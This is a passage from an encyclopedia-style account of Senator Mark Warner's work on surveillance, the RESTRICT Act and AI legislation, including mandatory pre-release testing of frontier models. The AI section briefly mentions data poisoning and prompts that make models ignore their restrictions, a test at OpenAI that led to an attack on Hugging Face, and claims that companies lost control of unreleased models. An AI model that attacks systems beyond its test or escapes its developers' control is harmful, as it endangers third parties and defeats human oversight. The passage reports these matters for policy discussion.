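The Biden White House endorsed the bill within hours, and more than 20 senators joined as sponsors. It then drew opposition from both left and right. Civil-liberties groups said the bill gave one cabinet secretary vague powers over what Americans could read and use, with little court review. It set criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison for any "person" who evaded an order, which critics said might include someone using a virtual private network to reach a banned app. Warner's office replied that the penalties were meant for companies and people engaged in sabotage or subversion. The critics had the stronger argument, since a prosecutor would apply the text and not the sponsors' intentions. Warner offered to amend the wording, but the bill never got a committee vote.

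In April 2024 Congress instead passed a law, with Warner's support, that targeted TikTok by name. That June the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's software under an order Trump had issued in 2019, so the government already had some of the power Warner wanted to give it, although on a weaker legal footing.

### Renewing Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), enacted in 2008, lets US agencies target foreigners abroad and collect their communications from US companies without individual warrants. The resulting database also includes messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and the FBI can search it for an American's name or email address without a judge's approval. Court opinions released in 2022 and 2023 showed that FBI staff had wrongly searched for protesters, crime victims and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

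As chair, Warner led the Senate effort to renew Section 702 in April 2024. He said that about 60 percent of the items in the president's daily intelligence briefing drew on it, and that agencies used it against terrorism, fentanyl trafficking and foreign hackers. He accepted that the FBI had abused it. But the bureau had since tightened its rules, the bill would write many of them into law, and searches using Americans' details had fallen from about 119,000 in 2022 to 57,000 in 2023. He opposed a warrant requirement as too slow for urgent cases. He also urged senators to reject every amendment, because any change would send the bill back to the House and let the authority expire.

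One of those amendments would have removed a broader definition of the companies that must assist. The old law covered telephone companies, email services and similar businesses. The special court that supervises the programme had ruled that one company, reportedly a data centre operator, fell outside that definition. The House responded by adding any service provider with "access to equipment" that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels, homes, libraries and restaurants. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns on civil liberties, argued that the wording still covered office landlords, gyms and cleaners, because they have physical access to routers. Since they couldn't hand over one target's messages as an email company can, they might have to give the National Security Agency access to the equipment itself, and with it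 everyone's traffic.

The Justice Department promised to use the new definition only for the type of company in the court case, but that promise did not bind later administrations. Warner conceded on the Senate floor that the definition could have been better drafted and promised to narrow it in that year's intelligence authorization bill. The amendment to remove the definition failed 34 to 58, and the renewal passed 60 to 34.

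Warner put a correction into the Senate's version of the authorization bill, limiting the definition to the type of provider in the court's rulings. The public could not have known exactly which providers that covered, because the relevant parts of the rulings were secret. Congress left the correction out of the final law in December 2024, weeks before Warner lost the chairmanship and Trump returned to office. Warner's promise to make the correction had helped pass the original bill, because senators relied on it.

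### The 2026 lapse and the intelligence director

The 2024 law renewed Section 702 for only two years. By June 2026 Warner had agreed on a long-term renewal with Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who succeeded him as chair, and Charles Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee. Then Gabbard resigned as director, and Trump chose Bill Pulte to fill the post temporarily. Pulte ran the federal housing finance agency and had referred several of Trump's perceived enemies to the Justice Department for alleged mortgage fraud. Democrats cited the referrals and his lack of intelligence experience in demanding a permanent nominee before they would act on Section 702, according to Roll Call's *Surveillance reauthorization stuck amid Trump’s Pulte pick* (2026).

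A procedural vote failed in the Senate on 5 June, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats, as CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* reported. The House rejected a short extension on 11 June, and the authority expired for the first time the next day. Thune, the Senate majority leader, blamed Democrats for linking the programme to Pulte. Democrats had openly made that link, but Thune was himself encouraging Trump to pick someone else. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026), a commentary hostile to the programme, blamed Trump for tying renewal to an unrelated voting bill. Some members of both parties wanted a warrant requirement and would have resisted a quick renewal in any case.

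Collection probably continued after the law expired, because the surveillance court approves the programme a year at a time and existing approvals can outlast the law. Baratta (2026), in *Pulte or Not, the Surveillance State Won't Stop*, accused both parties of pretending otherwise. If collection did continue, Democrats were risking less than their opponents said, and Warner overstated the danger in 2024 when he used the deadline as a reason to reject amendments.

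Trump meanwhile nominated Jay Clayton, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, as permanent director. On 14 June Warner said he hoped the Senate could confirm Clayton that week. Three days later Trump told Clayton not to attend his hearing and again demanded the voting bill. At the hearing on 15 July, Clayton would say only that Joe Biden had been "certified" as the winner of the 2020 election. Warner, who had known and liked Clayton for years, told ABC News he would vote against him because of that answer.

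The Senate confirmed Clayton on 28 July by 51 votes to 47, with no Democratic support. The same day, Pulte announced that he had cut the office's staff by about 30 percent within weeks, according to Roll Call's *Jay Clayton confirmed as director of national intelligence* (2026). Democrats now had the permanent director they had asked for, but Section 702 remained expired and senators in both parties were still asking for changes to it.

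### A fourth term

Warner won re-election on 3 November 2026 by nearly 23 points, compared with less than one point in 2014. Pope (2026) reported on election night, in *Warner wins handily in what he says will be his last term*, that Warner says this term will be his last. Democrats will hold 56 of 100 Senate seats when the new Congress meets in January 2027. They will then control the confirmation hearings for the heads of the security agencies, giving the next Intelligence Committee chair a power over nominees that Warner lacked when Gabbard and Clayton were nominated.

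Warner is "expected to regain the chairmanship" of the Intelligence Committee, according to Scott (2026) in *Two Va. senators poised to lead committees after long wait*. The majority leader appoints the chair of this committee directly. Virginia Scope's *Warner does not commit to Schumer as Democratic leader* (2026) reported that a week after the election Warner declined to commit to Chuck Schumer of New York for majority leader. Schumer stayed on as leader and on 3 December kept Warner as vice chair of the Democratic Conference, a party post separate from the committee. The Senate Democratic Caucus' *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026) lists leadership posts but no committee chairs, so Warner's return as chair had not yet been announced.

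## AI legislation and the dispute over mandatory testing, 2023–2026

Warner had worked on cybersecurity legislation before he turned to AI. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other AI companies to ask how they protected their models from attack. An attacker can, for example, corrupt the data a model learns from or word a request so that the model ignores its restrictions. Warner wanted the companies to fix such weaknesses before hospitals and banks came to depend on the technology, and he told them that some regulation would also be necessary.

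In February 2024, 20 technology companies meeting in Munich signed a voluntary agreement to fight deceptive AI content, such as faked recordings of candidates, in that year's elections. Warner welcomed the agreement, then wrote to the signatories in May to ask what they had done to carry it out. He published their replies in August and complained that few of the companies gave people a clear way to report an impersonation.

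### Early bills, 2024–2025

In May 2024 Warner and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act. Its best-known provision was a database of security breaches in AI systems, as The Verge's *AI security bill aims to prevent safety breaches of AI models* reported. Companies would have contributed to it voluntarily. The bill would also have set up a centre at the National Security Agency (NSA) to study attacks on AI, with a test-bed where outside researchers could try out such attacks. The bill never left committee, but in December 2024 Congress included the centre, without the test-bed, in the annual intelligence authorization act.

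Another AI provision in the intelligence bills would have required agencies to plan for national security threats from advanced AI. In the 2026 *Warner Statement on the White House's AI Legislative Framework*, Warner said that his committee had twice approved the requirement and that Trump's allies in Congress, whom he did not name, had twice killed it. He also compared the administration's AI proposals to its cybersecurity strategy: "several pages of broad goals, all of them short on substance."

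In November 2025, Warner and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a bill that would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained, and how many positions they had left unfilled, because of AI. The bill would measure job losses but not prevent them. It had not passed by the next summer, when Warner released a larger set of proposals. He expects the losses to come soon and to fall hardest on people early in their careers. In a February 2026 speech, he said AI would bring "economic disruption unlike anything we've seen" over the next two to seven years, although he expected enormous benefits within a decade (Egitto, 2026, *Sen. Warner seeks national edge on AI*).

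### The July 2026 package

Warner released "A Framework for America's AI Future" on 21 July 2026. It combined six new bills with earlier ones and others he planned to introduce, according to PYMNTS's *Top Democrat Unveils Broad AI Agenda With Focus on Financial Risk* (2026). One planned bill would make financial regulators address AI-generated content that could disrupt markets, such as a fake company announcement. Another bill would ban federal agencies from buying AI systems that can generate child sexual abuse material.

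The AI AGENT Act covers programs that carry out tasks for a user, such as comparing prices or moving money. Approved agents could connect securely to the big online platforms, and in return they would have to act in the user's interest and protect personal data, according to *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. The design resembles a 2019 social media bill of Warner's that would have let users move their data to a rival platform or appoint another company to manage their accounts. He compared that bill to the rule that lets people keep their telephone number when they change carrier, saying that as "a former cell phone guy" he had seen "what a game-changer number portability was". Warner made this comparison about social media, and extending it to AI agents is an inference from the similar designs.

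Data centres are a local issue for Warner, because northern Virginia has more of them than anywhere else in the world. His bill would require any facility that draws at least 25 megawatts to publish its water and electricity use, with fines of up to $100,000 a day for knowingly failing to report. AI data centres that did not meet a green-building standard would also lose a tax break that lets businesses deduct much of the cost of new equipment at once. A companion bill would spend the resulting revenue on retraining workers. The two aims conflict somewhat, since the more data centres met the standard, the less money there would be for retraining.

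The Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, S.5061, was the bill closest to the later dispute. It covers "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones, and defines them by what they can do rather than by the computing power used to train them. A model qualifies if it performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. A new board at NIST, the federal standards agency, would develop the tests for deciding which models qualify.

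A company would have to give the NSA access to such a model, including its weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned), at least 21 days before releasing it. The agency would run the model in a test-bed, where power companies and other infrastructure operators could check what it might do to their systems. The company would also have to enter the model in a public registry. A company that withheld access would get seven days' notice to withdraw the model and comply before facing a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

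But the company could ignore the NSA's findings. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, noted that release would not require government approval and that the bill did not specify what would happen if the NSA had not finished testing after 21 days. Reporting of AI incidents would remain voluntary, as in 2024. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) also relies on resources provided under President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. This suggests that Warner's staff reused parts of the earlier bill.

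Warner introduced S.5061 without a co-sponsor, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman is Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican.

### The September Act

Two months later, after a real accident had changed the debate, Warner proposed something much stricter. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in July had led to an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that Hawley was preparing a Senate investigation. On 16 September a coalition of advocacy groups urged the Senate to adopt binding standards and mandatory independent audits. In its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition argued that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

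Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September with two Democrats, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey. "I've got a basket full of legislation," he told Virginia reporters that day, adding that the issue finally seemed to have arrived. Belmore (2026), in *Warner says AI safety can't wait*, wrote that Warner linked opposition to data centres in Virginia neighbourhoods to public unease about AI.

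The Act would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Its members would be independent technical experts and representatives of the department, NIST, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. The board would set legally binding standards for developers, including standards for testing whether a model can find and exploit software flaws without human prompting and for securing the places where such tests happen. Standards for AI agents would cover which data and tools an agent may use and how much authority it has. *Warner Warns AI Risks ‘No Longer Theoretical’* (Gatz, 2026) reports that violations could bring fines of up to $250,000 each per day.

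Developers would also have to put safety plans in place and give the board a working copy of each new frontier model, including its weights, at least 45 days before release. For a model due out on 1 March 2027, the deadline would be 15 January. The table uses the same release date for Warner's July bill and Executive Order 14409, the voluntary testing scheme that Trump set up in June 2026.

| | Executive Order 14409 | July bill (S.5061) | September Act |
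|---|---|---|---|
| Is access compulsory? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Access before release | Up to 30 days | At least 21 days | At least 45 days |
| Date for a 1 March 2027 release | 30 January at the earliest | 8 February at the latest | 15 January at the latest |
| What follows testing | Voluntary cooperation | Guidance the company may ignore | Binding standards |
| Fine | None | At least $100,000 a day | Up to $250,000 per violation per day |

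Incident reporting also became compulsory. A company would have 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security. Congress had set the same 72-hour deadline for cyberattacks in its 2022 law, after Warner had sought 24 hours in 2021.

### Cruz's objection and the White House accord

Warner asked the Senate to pass the Act by unanimous consent on 29 September, after telling reporters that this "probably won't happen". Cruz objected. Because a single objection blocks such a request, its failure does not show how the Senate would have voted. The request was a way to put opponents on the record shortly before an election.

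Warner said on the Senate floor that he had pared the bill down as far as possible. He argued that if Congress failed on safety, it might never get to other problems, such as jobs and liability for what AI agents do. Schatz questioned whether companies heading for some of the largest share offerings in history would put safety ahead of profit.

Cruz shared the concern about safety but objected to the bill. He said it gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also thought a federal standard had to deal with the growing "patchwork" of state laws and that Congress should not legislate hastily or without both parties. He described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) covered both sides of the exchange.

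Cruz was working on a rival bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the majority leader and Warner's partner on the RESTRICT Act. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bipartisan bill within a week. By the morning of Warner's request, the talks had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). As in July, Warner had no Republican co-sponsor, and the Republicans he might have recruited were negotiating with another Democrat.

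A few hours later, the White House published a voluntary accord signed by Trump and the heads of leading AI companies. It made every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" and listed steps for doing so. Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson praised its "robust internal controls and layers of internal and external review". When asked why anyone should trust technology executives to regulate themselves, Trump said it was "because they're outstanding people".

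The text of the accord contains a better argument for it than Trump gave. Roll Call reported that the text leaves open the possibility that the companies' steps might eventually become law or regulation. This suggests that companies would try out methods of review first and Congress would make the useful ones compulsory later. The accord could also begin at once, while the Senate had nothing ready to pass.

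Trump had also announced that the government would rename AI "super intelligence". On the day of the signing, Warner said the president's answer to the companies' own warnings was "to rename it and tell the companies developing it to regulate themselves".

### What divides them

Warner gave the final judgment on safety to a board of officials and experts, Cruz gave it to independent judges, and the White House left it to the companies and their outside reviewers. Cruz's worry about the board has some merit. Civil-liberties groups raised a similar concern about the Commerce Department's powers under the RESTRICT Act, and most of the agencies on the board answer to the president. Under Trump, Warner's regulator might therefore be no stricter than the accord. Independent judges would avoid that problem, but someone would still have to give them technical evidence about a model before its release.

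Cruz's side did not oppose all government power over AI. A draft by Senate negotiators, probably from the Cruz–Klobuchar talks, would have placed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The power to block models goes further than anything in Warner's July bill. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

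Some Republicans were closer to Warner than to Trump on mandatory testing. Hawley called for mandatory testing before release in a Washington Post article published on the day of Cruz's objection. A year earlier, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had proposed that developers submit information on advanced systems to the Energy Department before deploying them (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025).

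The best argument for mandatory testing is that a company can leave a voluntary scheme when it has something to hide. Warner had seen a milder version of this problem in 2024, when companies broadly kept to the Munich accord but were vague about the details. The Hugging Face attack complicates his case because it happened during a company's own testing, so access 45 days before release could easily have come too late. The Act's standards for securing test environments address that danger more directly than its best-known provision, pre-release access.

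Preemption, the overriding of state laws by a federal one, may be the hardest point to settle. According to Maui Now, the White House argued that AI rules would work only if uniform and that conflicting state laws would hurt American innovation. In December 2025, Trump signed an order threatening to withhold federal money from states with AI laws he considered too burdensome, and Schatz led a bill to undo it. Cruz's complaint implies that Warner's Act would leave state laws in force. ARI's coalition also wanted to keep state laws, with federal rules as a minimum that states could exceed.

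Warner cites the Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 to strip a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill as evidence against preemption. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. The only senator to vote against removal was Tillis, Warner's partner on the 2024 bill. Companies reasonably complain about having to meet 50 sets of rules, but preemption without a federal law would leave them with almost no rules. Warner's side therefore considers it important that a federal law come first.

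The argument about China has the least evidence behind it. Warner argues in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) that the United States can have stronger safeguards without losing the race. Nobody has shown how much a 45-day wait would set the country back. The setback would probably be modest, since companies already test models before release and Trump's own scheme invites them to share a model up to 30 days ahead. Theft is a more serious risk, because every copy of a model's weights held by a government board would be another target for Chinese spies.

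Cruz was right that Warner was moving fast. Warner sought passage five days after introducing the Act, through a procedure that allows no amendments or committee debate. But Cruz's committee had held the milder July bill for two months, so Warner had little reason to expect waiting to help.

### The November outages

In mid-November 2026 a run of failures hit Microsoft's email, several large banks, Apple's online services and a classified NSA network. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the country on 13 November. Warner said on 17 November that there was no sign of a cyberattack and that the evidence so far "points toward legitimate efforts to secure our systems ...". He suggested that the failures happened because AI was finding software flaws so quickly that companies and agencies had to install many repairs at once, on systems that could not take such rapid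 change.

He called this assessment preliminary, and it remains unproven. The FAA traced its failure to a flood of data on its network, possibly from a site in Arkansas where a contractor had been installing a new router. The NSA blamed routine maintenance. IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) noted that neither agency mentioned AI-driven repairs. Marco Rubio, now secretary of state, said there was "no evidence" that the incidents were connected (Hagstrom (2026), in *Top Dem senator says AI is contributing to outages*). The commentator Kuo (2026), in *Patch Me If You Can*, found Warner's theory persuasive, although the explanations Kuo listed were a network upgrade, a router and a software release. Those are compatible with hurried security work, but ordinary outages have similar causes.

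Warner treated the failures as another reason to legislate. His office pointed reporters to the September Act, and on 19 November he called for a law that would make companies disclose AI vulnerabilities, according to Walsh (2026) in *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are…*. The Act's reporting rules would cover serious incidents at AI developers, but not obviously those at a bank whose systems failed because it had installed too many repairs.

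No further vote on the Act had been reported by early December, and it will lapse on 3 January 2027 if Congress does not pass it first. A reintroduced bill should have better prospects in the next Congress. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, is likely to succeed Cruz as its chair. In October she published AI principles that, like the Act, include federal testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). But Democrats will have 56 seats, so they will still need at least four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and then Trump's signature.
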